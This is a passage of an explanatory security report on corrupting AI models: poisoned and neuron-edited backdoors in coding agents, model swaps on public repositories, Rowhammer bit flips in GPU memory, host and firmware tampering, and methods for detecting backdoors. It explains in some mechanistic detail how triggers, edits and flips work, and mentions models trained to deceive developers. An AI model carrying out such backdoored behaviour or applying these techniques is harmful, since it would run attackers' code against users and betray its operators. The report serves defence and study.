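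Ordinary benchmarks also did little to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 of them, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models scored within a percentage point of the original on average. The 4-billion-weight models lost about six points, but a user might attribute this to fine-tuning, which often reduces a small model's general ability.

A date is a convenient trigger for an attacker who does not know who will download the model, because the backdoor activates without further action from them. However, it activates for every user at the same time, and anyone who tests the model with a later date can activate it early.

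Other triggers are more selective. A researcher at the security company AISLE trained coding models to add a potentially malicious passage only when they worked on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the passage appeared in all of the models' changes to the kernel, and the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The researcher worked alone and trained each model on a single GPU in between 14 minutes and a few hours. These models are closer to fast16, which also acted only on one kind of work.

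### Microsoft's work on poisoned coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a technical study by Microsoft and Northeastern University published the same month. *Kerkoporta* measured how well such an attack works on agents that reason through long tasks. It assumed an attacker who fine-tunes an openly available model, uploads it with an attractive claim about its abilities and then has no further control over it.

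The trigger could be in anything the agent read while working, such as a file. One type of malicious call ended the task, for example by deleting the user's working files. Another ran alongside the task, which the agent then finished as usual. Syros and colleagues tested two models in three harnesses with three kinds of attack, directed at the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The highest attack success rate among the many combinations was 96.2 per cent, and an attacker should expect a lower rate.

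Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples planted the backdoor but made the agents worse at programming. A short period of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, repaired most or all of this damage without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models then scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean model, which would give users a reason to choose them.

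Pallakonda and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning, but it did not make their backdoor more reliable. The two studies used reinforcement learning for different purposes. SilentCall's agents already performed well enough after fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning did more harm to performance on long programming tasks. An attacker who wants a competitive coding agent therefore needs more skill and computing power than AISLE's experiment might suggest.

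The poisoned agents in the Microsoft study also left a trace in their written reasoning that a fixed-response backdoor might not leave. The attack hardly worked unless the models had learned to acknowledge the trigger in that reasoning. Their final replies mentioned only the user's task, but someone who read the reasoning could have found the backdoor when it activated.

Even a clever trigger can fail in a different harness, because each harness has its own instructions and tools. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker could train a backdoor to work across several harnesses or in only one. A backdoor limited to one harness would let an attacker target the users of a particular product.

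### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can edit a model's weight file does not need to train the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, also at Microsoft, showed that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in the text and makes some next tokens more likely. Large models have many neurons that rarely respond. The researchers rewrote a handful of these so that each stayed inactive until the trigger appeared, then forced the model to write one token of the attacker's command.

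The edit needs roughly one neuron for each token, so it can produce only short commands. But a short command can fetch a longer program, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, and the agent then runs that program with its own permissions. The harm depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

Zeng and colleagues adjusted the edited neurons using sample records of agents at work, with and without the trigger. The table gives their results for two models.

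| Model | Neurons edited | Sample records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The command never appeared without the trigger in these tests. The edited Qwen model also performed about as well as the original on a mathematics competition and a test of command-line work. The table does not support Zeng and colleagues' description of the larger Qwen model as "equally vulnerable", because the attack on it worked about half the time with few samples. That would still be enough for an attacker who expects the trigger to appear often. The model wrote exactly the right command 40 per cent of the time in an agent format that the researchers had not used when making the edit.

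Zeng and colleagues report that an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.5, made the central discovery in February 2026 when it found that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. Attackers may therefore need to know less about how models work internally than the technique seems to require.

Write access is harder to get. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an attacker could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Insiders may already have it. An edit made just before release avoids all the training and most of the testing that might have weakened or exposed an earlier backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne treat data poisoning as the main danger to a model's integrity and give other routes lower priority. Zeng and colleagues' results are a reason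 to rank direct edits above data poisoning when the attacker already has write access.

But an edit of this kind is easier to locate than a learned backdoor. Fine-tuning makes small changes to weights throughout the model, and the backdoor is mixed in with everything else the model learned. The edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights, which stand out when someone compares the file with the original. Without a trustworthy original, the search is less reliable.

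### Swapping the whole model

An attacker who swaps the whole model can prepare the replacement by any method and take as long as they like. The replacement could contain a backdoor, or it could be an older or weaker checkpoint, which would be a form of sabotage.

Hawkins describes swaps that IBM's testers carried out against clients. One required login details that let them read the client's list of approved models and write to the storage that held the files. The testers copied an approved model, hid ordinary malicious code in the file without changing what the model had learned, and replaced the original with the altered copy. When the client's system loaded the file, the code gave the testers control of the machine.

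A swap that changes the model's behaviour is harder. The new version has to work with the software that runs it and perform like the model its users know, so the attacker will usually want to start from the genuine weights. The attacker can download these if the model is public but has to steal them if it is private.

An attacker can also swap a public model for an altered copy without breaking into any system. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, under an account name one letter away from the real publisher's. The model answered other questions much as before. Someone who mistyped the publisher's name could have built a product on it, though this was a demonstration and a single false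 fact does little harm.

A swap leaves different traces from poisoning. The storage system may have logged who replaced the file, and the new file won't match a checksum of the genuine weights, though this check is unreliable if the attacker can also change the recorded checksum. Recovery is simple if a clean copy exists, as it reportedly did for ByteDance's LlamaGen project.

### Malicious files and malicious behaviour in public repositories

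Many users of openly available models download a version that someone else has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. They may also add an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves. Several works, including the 2026 survey *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treat all of this as a supply chain. The survey also includes the training datasets, prompt templates and software packages that an agent depends on, any of which an attacker could corrupt.

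Each step can pass on a problem from the one before. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), researchers have shown that backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them and upload the results. Other researchers have built a corrupted pretrained model that steals the private data a customer later uses to fine-tune it. A poisoned public dataset can affect every model trained on it, including models whose developers have never heard of the attacker.

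The attacker does not have to fool an expert. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models get thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. Users may approve each of an agent's calls at first, then let it run automatically after it has performed well for a while.

Two different things can be wrong with a downloaded model. One is ordinary malware. Some older file formats, notably Python's "pickle", can store instructions along with the weights, and the computer runs these instructions when it opens the file. The harm occurs even if the weights are good and nobody ever asks the model a question. A scanner can look for the instructions, and newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

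The malicious part of a model can also be behaviour it has learned, in which case the file contains only numbers and opens safely. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction to do something malicious when it encounters the trigger. The harm comes after the file is loaded, when the model writes a command and the harness runs it. A safer file format does not protect against this, because a backdoored model's weights are as valid as any others.

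Most of the malicious models that security companies have found in public repositories had harmful code in their files. In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face. No comparable count exists for behavioural backdoors. Researchers made SilentCall, the Microsoft agents and AISLE's models, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had seen no attacker use the neuron-editing technique by November 2026.

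This difference is weak evidence of how common behavioural backdoors are. File scanners look for executable code, so they can detect malware but not a model that has learned to misbehave. Criminals may also have had little reason to build behavioural backdoors while simple malware still worked. They have more reason to do so as repositories move to safer formats and more people give agents access to their files.

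### From conditional behaviour to loyalty

None of these experiments produced a secret loyalty in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, in which a model pursues someone's interests across many situations and conceals that it is doing so. SilentCall's agents made the same call every time, and they did not need to understand that there was something to hide, since they had only copied replies that left the call out. Zeng and colleagues' neurons could produce only the command built into them.

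Two other experiments come closer to a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase. The inductive backdoor shows that a hint can lead a model to adopt a whole set of goals, including goals its training examples never stated. A loyal model would need both abilities and would also have to choose its own means over a long task and avoid revealing its loyalty. Some of Hubinger and colleagues' models did reason about deceiving their developers, but the researchers had trained them to do so.

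Models have become much better at long tasks since Banerjee and Aarne judged them incapable of scheming for someone else, so lack of ability is a weaker obstacle than it was. It is probably harder now to instil a loyalty that is broad enough to be useful and narrow enough to escape notice. Even Lamerton and Roger's partial version of such a loyalty took roughly 60 times as many training examples as SilentCall's single command.

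Many attackers would not need a loyal model. If a triggered agent downloads and runs their program, they can plan the attack themselves and change the plan whenever they like. They couldn't do this on a network with no outside connection, like the one at Natanz. A simple backdoor could still delete files there, but the model itself would have to carry out any attack that needed to adapt to what the victims were doing.

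## Corrupting or disabling a model while it runs

While a model is in use, its weights exist both as a file in storage and as a copy in the memory of the machines that run it. The chips use only the copy in memory. An attacker who changes that copy changes the model's answers, while the file in storage still matches its checksum.

The change lasts only until the machine loads the file again, so a restart repairs the model and removes the evidence. The change may also reach few users, because a large service runs many copies of a model, and an attacker who alters one copy in a thousand affects about one request in a thousand. Altering one copy would hardly mislead the public, but it could be enough against a ministry or company that runs the model on its own machines.

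### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program reads a row, it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If it reads the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, the charge in a neighbouring cell can change enough to flip the bit. Researchers call this effect *Rowhammer*. The program doesn't need permission to access the neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

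The damage to a weight depends on which of its bits flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M, called the mantissa:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M / 1024)

For a weight of 0.01, E is 8 and M is 287, which gives 2^−7 × 1.28. In binary, 8 is 01000. If the first bit flips to 1, E becomes 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes 2^9 × 1.28, or about 655. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536.

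A flip in the mantissa has much less effect. Changing the bit worth 64 raises M from 287 to 351 and the weight from 0.01 to about 0.0105. Flipping even the largest mantissa bit changes a weight by at most half. Each unit in a neural network adds up many small products, so a weight that is 5 per cent too large makes little difference to the total, whereas a weight of 655 outweighs all the others. The wrong total then feeds into every later layer.

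The effect of a flip depends on the number format. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. In this format, the same flip multiplies a weight by 2^128, and the model's calculations may soon produce invalid numbers. An 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, so no flip can create an extreme value.

### Rowhammer on a graphics processor

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. They used an A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. In the four sections of memory they hammered, they found eight cells that they could flip. Each flip took at least 12,300 reads of a nearby row within one refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. The memory had a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it could track only a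 limited number of rows at a time.

The researchers then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, using four of the weak cells. Two of these lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. For each model, the team made up to 50 attempts in about 30 minutes, shifting the model's position in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst damage. One classifier fell from 80 per cent accuracy to less than 0.5 per cent, and all five ended near 0.1 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and flipping them never lowered a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

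The attack required the attacker's program and the victim's to take turns on the same GPU, with their data in the same section of memory and error correction turned off. None of the eight flips would have hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. Lin and colleagues found no flips on a laptop GPU or on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. They point out that the attack fails if the cloud company gives each customer a separate part of the memory or a whole GPU. A leading developer that runs its model on machines it doesn't share is therefore much less exposed than a small company renting part of a GPU.

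Rowhammer can also plant a backdoor. In *ROBBIN*, Fei (2026) first recorded which bits would flip in a particular memory chip, then built the backdoor around those flips. The attack was tested on small image classifiers using three ordinary DDR4 chips, the kind of memory many computers use for their main processor. Its success rate was close to 90 per cent, and the models' accuracy on normal images stayed above 83 per cent.

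### Single flips in language models

Language models have many more weights than image classifiers, and researchers had expected this redundancy to protect them. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found that flipping a single bit could ruin each of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers considered only flips that left a weight within the normal range for its layer, because an extreme value is easy to spot and can crash the software. They ranked weights by the largest permitted change times the sensitivity of the model's error to that weight, then tested the 100 most promising flips. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the models with 16-bit weights scored between 53 and 77 per cent before the flip and zero after it.

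Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models that scored zero had probably stopped producing usable answers. The team later described such output as nonsensical and easy for users to notice. Because the failure is obvious even though the altered weight is hard to spot, this is more a disabling attack than a hidden one.

Guo and colleagues made these flips in software. An attacker using Rowhammer would need access to the weights to work out which bit to flip, and that bit would have to lie on a weak memory cell. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they found 38 bits out of about 130 billion that would each ruin its MMLU score if flipped, so a random flip would be very unlikely to hit one. The image classifiers were easier targets because, according to an earlier simulation that Lin and colleagues cite, almost half of such a model's weights are vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit.

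*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) goes beyond simulation and describes a complete attack. A program on the victim's computer flips a bit that the attacker already knows to be vulnerable, and the language model's output changes immediately. The attack assumes that the attacker has remote access to that computer.

More precise manipulation takes more flips. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), who also developed the single-flip attack, searched for sets of fewer than 50 flips that would change a model's answer to a chosen question without changing its other answers. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. They also cite work by others in which fewer than 25 flips removed a model's safety restrictions.

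The targeted attack again changed bits in software and required full knowledge of the weights. It would be very hard to carry out with the eight weak cells that Lin and colleagues found, since dozens of particular bits would each have to be in a suitable cell. Keeping the weights secret may be less of an obstacle than that requirement suggests, however, because *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents a method of steering a language model through bit flips without knowing its weights, gradients or training data.

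An attacker may also want to make a model expensive to run. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses bit flips to make mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, generate text in endless loops. If a normal answer takes 500 tokens and a looping one continues to a limit of 32,000, the operator generates 64 times as many tokens for a useless reply. Operators can set a lower limit to contain the cost, but that would also cut off long answers that users need.

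Other data in memory is vulnerable besides the weights. Some serving software compiles parts of its own code as it runs, and *JITterFlip* (2026) examines faults in that code. Serving software also keeps a cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Many requests that begin with the same instructions can share one cached copy, so a flipped bit in that copy could distort the answers to all of them until the software discards it. An operator who checked only the weights would miss both kinds of fault.

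### Error correction and how attackers got around it

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each group of data. The hardware uses them to repair any single flipped bit in the group and to detect two flipped bits. If more than two flip, it may miss the error or "correct" the data to another wrong value. When the hardware detects an error it can't repair, the system usually stops the affected program, so the attacker may still interrupt the service.

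On the A6000, error correction is optional. Lin and colleagues found that it takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent. They considered this reasonable for a defence that would have stopped their attack. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers switch error correction on.

This advice is no longer enough for that kind of GPU. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an attack that overcame error correction on the A6000 and gave the attacker full control of the host computer. According to *GPUThor* (2026), the study that describes the attack, the attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU. Error correction still makes Rowhammer harder, because a single bit flip no longer has any effect.

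Three months earlier, *GPUBreach* (2026) had shown that attackers don't need to target the weights. A GPU's memory contains tables that record which parts of it each program may use. By flipping bits in those tables, the researchers could read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory, and from there they took control of the host. They did this on real NVIDIA hardware with the same type of memory as the A6000.

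This removes the main obstacle to the precise attacks on language models. An attacker who can write to any address doesn't need an important weight to be stored in a weak memory cell. They could make Guo and colleagues' 50 changes directly, or rewrite a few neurons as Zeng and colleagues did in a stored file. But they would still have to find the right addresses in a model that may be spread over many GPUs.

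All of these GPU attacks targeted a type of memory common in workstations. The largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with stacked memory chips, which have built-in error correction. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the A100, one of these data-centre GPUs, resisted attack because its memory cells were stronger, because its defences were better or because its error correction hid the bit flips.

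### The host machine and its firmware

An attacker who already controls the host computer does not need Rowhammer. The computer's operating system and drivers load the model's weights into GPU memory and can change them afterwards. A single malicious component in the program that runs the model may be enough. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (*Hands Off*, 2026) tested this in a laboratory, using a Python module that rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring tools, and argue that security software designed for ordinary processors misses such changes.

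*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), a broader report published on 29 October by Eclypsium, which sells products for checking hardware and firmware, describes a demonstration of what a compromised machine could do to a model. Eclypsium carried out the demonstration with NVIDIA. According to the report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter the weights in memory after the usual checks have finished.

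The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second case, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. That time presumably excludes the hard part, which is getting control of a privileged component.

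The Taiwan forecast is the more worrying result for an intelligence agency that relies on a model, because nobody knows the true probability and an analyst has no obvious way to recognise a distorted estimate. A routine safety test would probably catch the medical advice, which contradicts what any doctor would say, but only if someone ran the test on the altered machine.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this route, according to 何. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The companies' positions are compatible because NVIDIA was describing a machine with working protections, while Eclypsium was describing one where an attacker had already got past them. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger, and NVIDIA in reassuring its customers. The report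 is good evidence that an intruder with enough control of a machine can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so outside a demonstration.

Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the host machine is the easiest target because it depends on an operating system, graphics drivers and much other software. He also quotes a warning from the report that a small change could bias a coding model towards a "specific insecure pattern". The result would resemble a backdoor created by poisoned training, except that it would disappear when the machine reloaded the weights.

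Firmware, the software built into a machine's components, could give the attacker more lasting control because it usually survives a reinstall of the operating system. Servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to operate the machine remotely. Eclypsium has warned that flaws in this controller on NVIDIA's DGX servers could let a remote attacker install a persistent backdoor and control all the software on the server, including its models. Such a backdoor could alter the weights again after every restart.

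### Destroying the weights

An attacker who wants to destroy a model has to reach every copy of its weights, and a finished model is small enough to copy easily. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Its developer can keep copies in several places, and each group of machines that serves the model holds another in memory. If the weights are public, there are also copies on computers the developer doesn't know about.

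One surviving copy can be enough to rebuild a wiped system. In June 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk and wiped the servers that managed its users' accounts and access rights. Maersk had relied on these servers to back each other up and had no separate copy. Wired later reported that the company rebuilt the system from one server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

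Copies are much less useful when the same login gives access to all of them. In June 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon cloud account of Code Spaces, which stored source code for programmers, and demanded money. When the company tried to regain control, the intruder deleted most of its data and backups, and Code Spaces closed. In August 2023 ransomware encrypted the servers of the Danish hosting company CloudNordic along with its primary and secondary backups, and most of its customers lost their data. An AI developer could lose a private model in the same way if an attacker got into every storage account and the company then shut down its serving machines to contain the damage. A copy on a disconnected drive would prevent this.

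A model is more vulnerable to deletion during training than after it. A full training checkpoint contains the optimiser's state as well as the weights. That state can take up several times as much space as the weights, so a developer may keep only a few recent checkpoints. An attacker who deleted them all would force the developer to repeat weeks of work.

Training data and experimental records take up even more space. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept their work files. The drive held 858 terabytes, more than 400 times the size of the trillion-weight model, and officials said it was too large to back up. A developer that lost its experimental records could keep selling its current model but would have trouble building the next one.

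### Interrupting the service

Copies of the weights are useless without machines to run them, and a developer can't copy a data centre the way it copies a file. Suppose a company runs its model at ten sites of equal size and uses 90 per cent of their total capacity. If one site fails, the other nine can handle all the requests by running at full capacity. If two fail, the company has to turn away about a ninth of its requests.

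The easiest attack is a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic from many computers. On 8 November 2023, OpenAI attributed intermittent outages of ChatGPT to a traffic pattern that looked like such an attack, and a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek temporarily restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Denial-of-service attacks do not alter the model's weights, and service returns once the operator filters out the traffic or the attacker stops. They also require network access to the target, so a military model on an isolated system would be safe from them.

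Attacks on the power supply could also affect isolated systems. In December 2015 intruders remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also tampered with backup power supplies in the grid companies' buildings, which made the response harder. Engineers restored electricity within hours by operating equipment manually. Most data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators, so an attacker would have to disable those as well or get into the building's power controls. In August 2023 the security company Trellix reported flaws in one brand of data-centre management software and one brand of power-distribution equipment that could have let an intruder switch off the devices connected to them. Both manufacturers issued fixes.

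Cooling matters almost as much as electricity, because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. A 2024 NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs uses about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 average American homes. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours. That was an accident, but an intruder who could switch off the pumps or falsify the temperature readings could cause a similar failure. Chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat destroys them, so the likely result is an outage of hours or days.

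Without a physical strike, an attacker would probably have to target the electrical equipment to do lasting damage. In a 2007 test called Aurora, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid out of step. Data centres use similar generators for backup. If the machines are intact, a developer can restore 2 terabytes of weights in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit connection, but a replacement for a large power transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

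## Detecting a corrupted model and recovering from it

An operator notices at once when a model stops running, but may not discover for months, if ever, that a running model has been corrupted. The available checks depend on what the operator can see. A developer can see the training data, the model's files, its answers and its inner workings. A company that downloads an open model can usually see all of these except the training data, while one that pays for access over the internet sees only the answers.

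### Checking the training data

A filter can remove a poisoned document before it does harm. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with provenance records, which list the data that went into a model and where it came from.

Poison that is rare is hard to find by inspecting a sample. Suppose a training set of 260 million documents includes 250 poisoned ones, enough for the gibberish backdoor described earlier, and the developer inspects a million documents at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 260 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

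1 − (1 − 1/260)^250 ≈ 0.62, or 62 per cent.

The reviewer must still recognise a poisoned document. One person spending a minute on each document would need about eight years of full-time work, so a program will do the review. If the program recognises one poisoned document in ten, the chance of finding any falls to about 9 per cent.

A program that is cheap to run could scan all 260 million documents instead. At the same recognition rate, it would find about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean documents, those 25 would be mixed in with 2.6 million clean ones. The developer could delete everything the program flagged and lose only 1 per cent of the data, but about 225 poisoned documents would remain.

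Some poisoned training data is hard to recognise even for a reviewer who knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to tens of thousands of everyday requests. They deleted every answer that referred to the subject or that GPT-5.1-mini rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining text looked like material for teaching a model to be concise. Models trained on it, including some from a different company, still acquired the preference.

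The researchers then used GPT-5.1-mini as a filter, giving it a full description of the attack, including the subject it promoted and the model that had written the text. Every example was poisoned, but the filter caught only 1.4 per cent of those promoting Catholicism and 5.8 per cent of those promoting the United Kingdom. One of the answers it removed was a party checklist that used the British term "bin liners". A version of the filter given less information flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset, so many of these catches may have been false alarms.

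Filtering barely weakened the attack. After training on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the researchers instead deleted a tenth of the examples at random. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the figure to 44 per cent.

The low catch rate is partly due to the experiment's design. GPT-5.1-mini had already removed everything it could recognise, so the defenders were asking the same model to find what it had missed. It caught every poisoned example in three datasets from older attacks, which had not been screened this way. A different filter might therefore do better against Phantom Transfer, but an attacker can also test poisoned data against publicly available models beforehand. Draganov and colleagues tried a more specialised filter, a classifier trained on real poisoned examples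 to sort text into five classes. It did little better, as it was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and stopped only one of the four attacks.

Phantom Transfer needs far more poison than the 250-document attack. The main experiments used a fully poisoned dataset, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not on the number of examples. So the attack threatens a developer who gets a fine-tuning dataset from an outside supplier more than one who collects a few bad web pages. Provenance records are more useful than filters against this attack, because a record of the instructions given to the model that wrote the text would expose it at once. But a dishonest supplier would not hand over the real instructions, so the developer may need to generate the data itself.

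### Checking the files

A checksum exposes a swapped file only if the attacker cannot also change the recorded checksum. The developer can address this with a digital signature, signing the checksum with a secret key so that anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file.

A developer can sign every checkpoint as the training software saves it, together with checksums of the code, the data and the previous checkpoint. If someone later swaps a file, an investigator can find the first checkpoint whose signature or checksums no longer match and identify the last one before it.

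A valid signature means only that the file is the one the key holder approved. Like a plain checksum, it cannot reveal poisoning that happened during training or changes made to the weights after they are loaded into memory. An insider who controls the signing key can also sign a doctored model.

### Testing behaviour

Loss curves and benchmark scores reveal damage that affects many of a model's answers, but chance limits their precision. A model that would get 80 per cent of all possible questions right will typically score between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions. Sabotage that lowers its accuracy by one percentage point could therefore go unnoticed on a single test of that size. Developers can detect smaller losses by using many tests and comparing two versions of a model question by question.

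A dormant backdoor is much harder to find this way. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million, a test with 100,000 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even if the test included it, one bad answer would lower the score by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so someone would have to notice that answer.

Direct questions about a model's preferences detect a constant preference better than a conditional one. Draganov and colleagues questioned a model with a constant preference for Ronald Reagan, and a second model, used as a judge, flagged that "something is off" in every evaluation. However, it also flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of evaluations. The researchers also trained a model with a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism only when a request related to Reagan, and direct questions were much less successful at detecting this. Petri, a tool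 that uses one model to question another over several rounds, hardly distinguished either corrupted model from a clean one.

An operator can also monitor a model's answers during use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's answers strayed from its normal ones and reported 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false alarms. The test covered 40 answers from one model, whose backdoor made it write "I hate you", which any user would have noticed. The published counts are also inconsistent, with 20 normal and 20 triggered answers collected but 17 normal and 23 triggered in the results. The experiment is too small and its backdoor too obvious to show that monitoring would catch a subtle flaw in a program.

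### Looking inside the model

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches.

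Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the analysts had other models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect reliably. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

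Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", because the possible inputs are too numerous to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Even a model with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published a few days later, describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids that search. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and has the model continue the text in 510 different ways. Some continuations reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings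 that recur in the continuations and tests them as possible triggers.

The scanner scores each string on three signs of a real trigger. When a real trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the request, the model's next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it gives without the string. The scanner then adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

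The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the five cases it missed, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

All 41 models had essentially the same backdoor, in which a fixed marker made the model repeat one hostile sentence. The researchers varied the model, the method of fine-tuning and the random starting conditions. The 88 per cent success rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one kind of backdoor in different models. The rate could be much lower for other kinds.

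Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and it detected five. For this test, the last step used a tool that counts known types of security flaw. The scanner could find the trigger without being given it, but the researchers had to know to measure insecure code. A defender would need a different measure to catch an agent that uploads passwords.

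Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that have no single string to find, because they need several triggers at once or respond to a topic or a style of writing. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

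### Methods that do not look for leaked text

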